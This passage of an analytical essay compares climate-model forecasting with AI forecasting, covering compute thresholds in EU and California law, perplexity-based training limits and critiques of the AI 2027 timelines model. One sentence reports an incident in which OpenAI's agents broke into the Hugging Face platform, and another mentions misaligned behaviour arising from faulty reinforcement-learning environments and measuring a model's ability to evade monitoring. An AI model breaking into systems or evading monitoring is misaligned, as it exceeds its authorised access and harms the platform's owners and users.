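The discount rate matters a great deal here, even if the AI arrives next year, because extinction is permanent. If a developer refuses a delay that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, an observer might conclude that the developer cares much less about the future than Stern does.

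But the observer would have to know what the developer believes about the delay. If Anthropic, which doubts that pausing alone would help, expects a reduction of only 0.005 points, it should refuse the delay even at Stern's rate. A company also bears its own costs, such as lost revenue, that have little to do with the world's welfare. And someone who thinks mainly of existing people, as Bostrom does in his paper, might refuse for the sake of patients whom AI could save. The observer could not tell these explanations apart from a single decision. In Bostrom's model, the observer could not even tell whether a developer who launches early has a high or low discount rate.

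Governments' slow progress on emissions does not prove that they discount the future at 5%, since free riding would produce the same delay.

The climate critique therefore applies directly to GATE and to the models of Jones and Bostrom, where anyone can change the discount rate and see how the results change. It does not apply in the same way to company roadmaps, which have no rate to change. A developer could still open its judgement to criticism by stating how much a delay of, for example, six months would have to reduce risk to be justified, and how much it expects that delay to reduce risk. Others could then dispute each figure separately.

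## Compute trajectories and the rules built on them

Laws in the European Union and California impose duties on AI developers based on the compute used to train their models, and many forecasts of AI progress start from how fast that compute is growing. Climate models also depend on technology trends estimated outside the model. In the best-documented failure of such a trend, modellers were far too pessimistic about solar power.

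### How the forecasts of solar power went wrong

*The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues, 2017) found that models consistently underestimated how fast solar power would spread. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures most modellers consult, predicted growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010. Actual growth averaged 38%, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest Post*, which summarises the study. Even Greenpeace, which had no reason to understate solar's prospects, projected too little growth. Compounded over twelve years, growth of 16% a year multiplies capacity by 6, 32% by 28, and 38% by 48.

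The error in costs was larger. In 2022, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 IAM projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. At the average projected rate, an installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but it actually cost about $20.

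Much of the error came from how the models handled learning. Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, typically by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If that percentage is 20% and the total grows by 16% a year, it doubles about twice in ten years and the cost falls by 38%. If the total grows by 38% a year, it doubles between four and five times and the cost falls by 65%. Cheaper panels then attract more buyers, which speeds up growth again. Most IAMs in Carbon Brief's 2018 comparison left out this feedback because modellers set the cost for each future year in advance. Some teams also set a minimum cost.

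Creutzig and colleagues also point to government support specifically for solar. Governments bought panels while they were still expensive. A model that minimises energy costs would have included few panels at those prices, unless its equations accounted for the later savings from early purchases.

As a result, the pathways relied heavily on coal with carbon capture, nuclear power and biomass, and very little on solar. Fraunhofer ISE's *New Study* reports that earlier work had given solar 5–17% of the world's electricity in 2050, whereas Creutzig and colleagues expected 30–50%. PIK's *Solar energy underestimated by a factor of three* (2017) takes its title from this gap, although the factor compares two projections and nobody can check it until 2050. Pessimism about solar probably also made BECCS look more necessary than it was, reinforcing the other of the pathways' two best-known errors,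 which was excessive optimism about BECCS.

### The parts of a compute projection

A projection of training compute has four parts:

training compute = value of the chips × operations per second per dollar × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose that each year a developer uses chips worth 2.5 times as much, gets 1.4 times as much speed per dollar, and runs training for 1.3 times as long. These rates multiply, so training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. The numbers are illustrative, but the result is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of fourfold to fivefold growth a year since 2010.

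None of the parts can keep growing at these rates for long. A 100-day training run that gets 30% longer every year would last a full year after five years, and by then the developer would do better to wait for newer chips. Spending matters most. In the example, if it grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, training compute rises 56-fold over four years instead of 429-fold.

Epoch AI also examined the physical limits in 2024. It estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Electricity was the tightest constraint, and chip production would have allowed over four times as much compute. A 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years at fourfold annual growth and 5.7 years at fivefold growth, a small difference by the standards of AI forecasting. Sarma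 and colleagues count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from hardware economics and companies' existing investments.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so forecasters multiply compute by an efficiency factor to get "effective compute". Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That range means efficiency grows by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

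Nobody measures this factor directly. Epoch AI uses the trend in model capabilities and data on how much compute each model used to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute. It attributes the rest to better software, so any error in accounting for compute also makes the efficiency estimate wrong.

There is now good reason to suspect such a mistake. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some had taken far less. He said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One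 participant in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and reworked his estimate on the assumption that the true number was four times lower. If outsiders overestimated compute by a factor of four, they also underestimated the contribution of algorithms by the same factor.

These two errors cancel out in a forecast of capabilities, because it depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, but they don't cancel out in a legal threshold that depends on compute alone.

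Algorithmic efficiency depends on how much research people and AI systems do, much as the cost of solar depended on how much solar people built. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A forecaster who enters a fixed efficiency gain for every future year leaves out this feedback, just as modellers left out learning in solar. Even Epoch AI's GATE captures it only in part.

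Underestimating solar made climate policy look more expensive than it was, but a similar error about algorithmic efficiency makes AI rules look stricter than they are.

### The thresholds in law

A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that used less compute.

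California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Even the count of operations is less exact than it looks, because SB 53 treats integer and floating-point operations alike and does not specify their precision. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Two training runs of the same length on the same hardware could therefore differ more than fourfold in the number of operations counted under the law.

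In a 2025 forecast for GovAI, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% ranges). They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year, so a regulator with a fixed budget would have less time for each one. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

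The forecast had to rely on outside estimates of compute because companies usually keep their real figures secret. If other developers' compute is as far below those estimates as Anthropic's, the counts are too high, particularly for the 10^26 threshold. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but says Anthropic has no access to their data.

### How a threshold slips

If algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t after *t* years. The compute it needs falls tenfold after

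t = ln 10 / ln g

years.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Years until a capability needs a tenth of the compute | FLOP needed after three years for what now takes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10^23 |

With Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a tenfold fall in required compute takes 2.2 years, or between 1.4 and 3.9 years across the range of five to fourteen months. A government that writes a compute threshold into law to cover a particular level of capability can therefore expect it to be off by a factor of ten within about one parliamentary term.

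Anthropic has already proposed a correction of this size. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The 10^26 figure dates from a US executive order of October 2023. An efficiency gain of about 2.4-fold a year, well within the range of published estimates, would require a tenfold cut over the two years and eight months between those dates. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also argued on practical grounds that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that model-sharing platform, outside the scope of regulation.

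Whether a threshold should fall depends on its purpose. If a government wants to cover every model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If it wants to cover the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. With efficiency growing threefold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, two such thresholds that start at the same number will be 180-fold apart after two years, so one fixed number cannot serve both aims for long.

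McCandlish disclosed that some of the Claude models that pushed the frontier in 2026 were below California's compute threshold. This weakens the argument that a high fixed threshold is safe because new dangers appear first in the largest models, so models that fall below it have only abilities regulators have already seen elsewhere.

Compute is a less stable basis for a threshold than CO2 is for a carbon budget. A tonne of CO2 emitted in 2030 will warm the planet by about as much as a tonne emitted today, but the capability developers can get from a given number of FLOP changes every year.

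### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the early research linking compute to capability was about pretraining.

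The second stage has since become far more important. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. Both changes came roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

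The law counts reinforcement learning towards training compute, but a FLOP spent on it may add much more or much less capability than a FLOP spent on pretraining. A regulator can therefore no longer use the total to predict how capable a model will be.

The rules do not count the compute a model uses when it answers questions. In December 2024 Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that measures of scale now had to include compute spent after training. By a rough calculation, a model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) needs about 200 billion operations (FLOP) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and one with a thousand times as much reasoning takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The extra reasoning may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but it would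 take fifty million such answers to match a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Extra thinking has diminishing returns, which limits the problem somewhat. Companies often plot performance against compute on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that performance rises by the same amount each time compute increases tenfold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that the chart OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, doesn't show whether the model did better than brute force. But a developer or government with a large budget can afford several tenfold increases on a task that matters to it.

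### Perplexity as a limit

A measure of the finished model would avoid some of these problems. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At every point in the text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

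loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. With a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The passage appears in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

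A perplexity threshold detects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because better pretraining algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same. A METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models, which show how wrong an extrapolation could have been. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If developers had agreed on a limit 0.05 below the current level, they would have reached it in more than two years at the old rate and in about four months at the new one.

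This evidence comes from one company and a small set of text, all from OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code would predict this text better, but not necessarily other text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how it was measured, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. If the acceleration is real, forecasters who relied on the 2022–2025 trend made a larger version of the IEA's mistake with solar.

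### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the figures.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table shows three OpenAI models whose scores differed greatly from what their losses would suggest, with GPT-4o for comparison.

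| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

*Compiled from 凤凰网科技 and, for the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, from Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.*

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

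Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that at once but might miss subtler tricks, and some honest changes to training would be hard to classify.

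The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Climate modellers met a similar effect when they set a temperature target only for 2100. The solver could shift emissions to earlier decades, which the target did not cover, and warming could overshoot before 2100.

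Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies because their models split text differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.53. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly said that such adjustments were possible.

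Larsen and colleagues worry more that improvements will accumulate unused if companies stop training stronger models but keep improving their algorithms. If pretraining efficiency triples during a one-year limit, for example, a developer can apply the whole gain in its first training run after the limit ends, and someone who steals the algorithms can apply it sooner. They also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

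They still support the proposal because a temporary delay has value even if some of the progress comes back later, and companies could extend a first standard to cover reinforcement learning and algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute or a waiting period before companies use new models. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure raises the same difficulty Anthropic has had in measuring its own research threshold.

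The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Pachocki had already listed the neglect of reinforcement learning and the difficulty of comparing companies among the weaknesses of the idea. He also listed the fact that the loss does not correspond to any particular danger. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but the loss does not measure how a model compares with a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Until someone can predict this, a limit of 0.70 or 0.68 will be a convention about when to stop and check.

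### Compute as a first filter

The usual defence of compute thresholds accepts most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. But they considered it the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look, because developers know it early and regulators can verify it from outside.

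Developers can estimate training compute before they train a model, which is an advantage over perplexity and capability tests. For ordinary language models, training compute in FLOP is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A developer planning a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens can therefore calculate, before buying any computing time, that it will need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

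A first filter also does not need to be accurate if its mistakes do little harm. If it wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer has to submit a notification and run some tests, while wrongly leaving out a dangerous model could do far more harm. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 fits this reasoning, and McCandlish accepts that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. McCandlish also wants regulators to look beyond single training runs, at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

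The defence does not cover international agreements that would use compute to stop dangerous AI altogether, because a single missed project can be the failure they are meant to prevent. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors could watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, more clusters are large enough, and another participant in the thread concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumed. Nesov was less worried, because the strongest Claude models may have needed more compute than the rest.

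Slippage is manageable in national laws if someone regularly corrects the number. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and SB 53 requires a California agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from January 2027. If efficiency triples annually, a threshold that lawmakers adjust every year will be off by a factor of three at worst, compared with a factor of 243 after five years without a change.

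## Capability timelines and the curves behind them

Forecasters cannot predict when AI will be able to do a particular job just from how much compute developers will use, so many measure what models can do now and extend the trend. The date they get depends heavily on the kind of curve they choose, and curves that fit the existing data about equally well can give dates many years apart.

### How METR measures time horizons

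Most of these forecasts start from a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates task length to the chance of success. In a simple form:

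P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025 the best public model had a 50% horizon of about one hour. If b is 1, such a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is thus a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, so a forecaster's choice between them affects the forecast.

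METR's first results showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found about the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

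The choice between these two rates makes a large difference. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach 2,000 hours in 22 months if each doubling took 3.6 months, but in 40 months if each took 196 days.

The horizon has become hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of these it had to guess how long a person would take.

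Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect forecast dates less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about these times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift dates by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time more.

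Doubling the horizon also does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons, when models were passing through this easy range, may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

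### The equation behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a timelines model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does their programming far faster and more cheaply than their best engineers. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend until the 80% horizon was long enough for that job. Jurkovic thought the job would require a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would require a horizon of ten years.

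Each forecaster gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time T0. If H0 is the starting horizon, then

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/T0)

They gave another 40% or so to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. They set T0 at 4.5 months and α at 10%, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

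t = T0 · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for n gives the horizon at any time:

H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

As n grows, the total time approaches a limit of T0/α, which is 45 months with these values, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The doubling time gives the same result. At time t it is T0 − αt, so with α at 10% it shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and falls from 4.5 months to zero in 45 months.

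The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to each forecaster's threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Reduction per doubling (α) | Months until 1.5-month horizon | Months until 10-year horizon | Months until infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

*Calculated with T0 at 4.5 months, before any speed-up from AI doing research.*

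Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. On the exponential curve, the horizon reaches Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's, but with α at 20% the gap is less than two months. When α is high, the choice of threshold barely affects the date, because the horizon passes every threshold at nearly the same time.

With α at 10%, the starting point hardly matters either. If the 80% horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, far too short for any real task, it would need about 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but only 15 months with α at 10%, and the horizon would still become infinite in month 45.

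### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out this equation from the code. The forecasters had described the rule in words without giving the formula, so its built-in limit was easy to miss. A Reddit user had already run the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035, and the most likely date was in mid-2026.

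titotal accepted that an equation can break down eventually and still be useful in the short run. The larger objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to choose this one. They had run their simulation many times, drawing most of its inputs at random from a range of plausible values. The 80% range for T0, for example, ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which by itself moves the infinite horizon from month 25 to month 90. But they used exactly 10% for α and exactly 15 minutes for H0 in every run. The broad spread of dates in their results therefore left out uncertainty about α, one of the inputs that mattered most.

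One of the forecasters' arguments for the curve was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this for AI, because there is much less training material on long projects than on short ones. The forecasters also pointed to METR's finding that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, though METR had warned that this might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents.

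AI companies also seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, and the forecasters took this as a sign that the trend was speeding up. But shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was when it is measured by release date. If an older model waited seven months for release and a newer one waited only one, their release dates are six months closer together than the dates they finished training. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

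To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and grew faster than an exponential. One was the superexponential from *AI 2027*, with an α of 8.4% and a first doubling of about 4.6 months, and the other was a curve that could never become infinite. They fit the data almost equally well, but for 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave a time horizon of a few months.

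This is structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of a model's equations rather than the values put into them. Drawing thousands of random values for T0 does not reduce it, because every run uses the same formula. titotal then sketched six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, with superhuman coding arriving anywhere from less than a year away to never.

The model also assumed, for both kinds of curve, that AI would speed up research as it improved, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. titotal ran the assumption backward and found that it implied research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

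Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which first estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation did not use it. Each forecaster entered a date range directly, and Lifland told titotal that the fit had only "informed" these ranges. titotal first criticised the write-up for leaving this out, then found the ranges in a table and apologised, but still thought most readers would assume the simulation used the curve.

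A widely shared graph labelled as the *AI 2027* prediction also did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland confirmed that it was meant to give "a rough sense" of the forecast. After comparing it with simulation runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it was not representative. People who checked new AI models against the graph were testing a curve that the forecasters had never used to calculate a date.

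### How the forecasters replied

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication, accepted some of its points and disagreed with others. In a June 2025 online revision, he let α vary, published tests of several assumptions and pushed his estimates about two years further into the future. His preferred method then gave a median of 2030. But the revised model also gave a probability of about 90% that growth would eventually become superexponential, sometimes after a delay, and titotal found no good reason for such a delay.

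METR's definition does not support the forecasters' main theoretical defence, which is that AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon should eventually become infinite. METR measures whether an AI completes a task, regardless of whether a person would do better, so the horizon stays finite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer. The *AI 2027* write-up had already acknowledged this. Even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, that would not determine whether each doubling in 2026 takes 10% or 2% less time than the last.

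The climate critique largely applies here. Experts disagreed about α, changing it moved the result by years, and people who read only the scenario had no practical way to notice this. But the *AI 2027* code was public and only about 300 lines long, so an outsider could test it in his spare time and publish the results within about two months. Few outsiders could have done this with an IAM.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

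Before METR's measure existed, forecasters mostly compared AI with the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, allowing for better algorithms. Its median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson's later takeoff model added the effect of AI automating AI research and gave 2040. With more recent data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

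These figures come from the *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The new model combines both approaches, using METR's horizons instead of the brain to estimate how much effective compute AI needs. It then simulates how AI speeds up research. The group warns that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

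With Lifland's central values, the old model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve, or September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
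| New estimates of inputs, mostly about horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |

Only a small part of the delay came from new evidence. The forecasters say they had not realised that the old model assumed software improvements do not get harder to find. The model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's effect on research between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Ordinary mistakes like these can matter as much as the disputed assumptions that critics of IAMs often worry about.

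The shape of the curve still changed the forecast by years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, preferred a superexponential curve and expected an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, in late 2029. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. With a pure exponential and nothing else changed, his forecast would have been 2034. With an exponential that doubled every four months, in line with recent data, it was 2030.

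The forecasters also adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model. This is a reasonable precaution, but someone who reruns the published model will not get the forecaster's actual prediction.

### Back towards earlier dates

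The dates moved again in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about how good the model seemed and could not have come from METR's measurements. On a four-month exponential, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

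By August, the forecasters were less happy with the method itself, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about how quickly the doublings would speed up. titotal had raised both problems over a year earlier. The forecasters added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and they now favour the uplift method. It extrapolates the growth in programmers' speed gain over working without AI, which is 0.5 if AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, until the gain reaches the level expected of an automated coder.

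The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term describes the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the best human researchers without it. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%.

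The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of this was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their August forecasts.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
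|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all forecasters) | 2027 |

*The superhuman coder dates come from the models' central values; the other rows are the forecasters' medians or stated expectations.*

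For the new forecast, the group kept the existing model but used only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. Their median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Selecting the matching runs is a sensible way to use new evidence if the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. But the group was also asking why its model had not predicted the acceleration, and had no firm answer. If the equations are wrong, they are also wrong in the runs that match November's figure. The simpler methods reduce this risk somewhat because they depend less on those equations, though most of them draw on the same company's recent progress. The central estimate also still depends on METR's largely redacted evidence.

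In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) drew a more limited conclusion, seeing strong evidence that AI would soon automate its own research but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet held research back, though such a shortage could still do so later.

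### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, cuts these to eight. It was prompted by the larger model's sensitivity to one parameter, which plays the same role as α and could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note leaves out time horizons because they are too poorly defined to determine that parameter.

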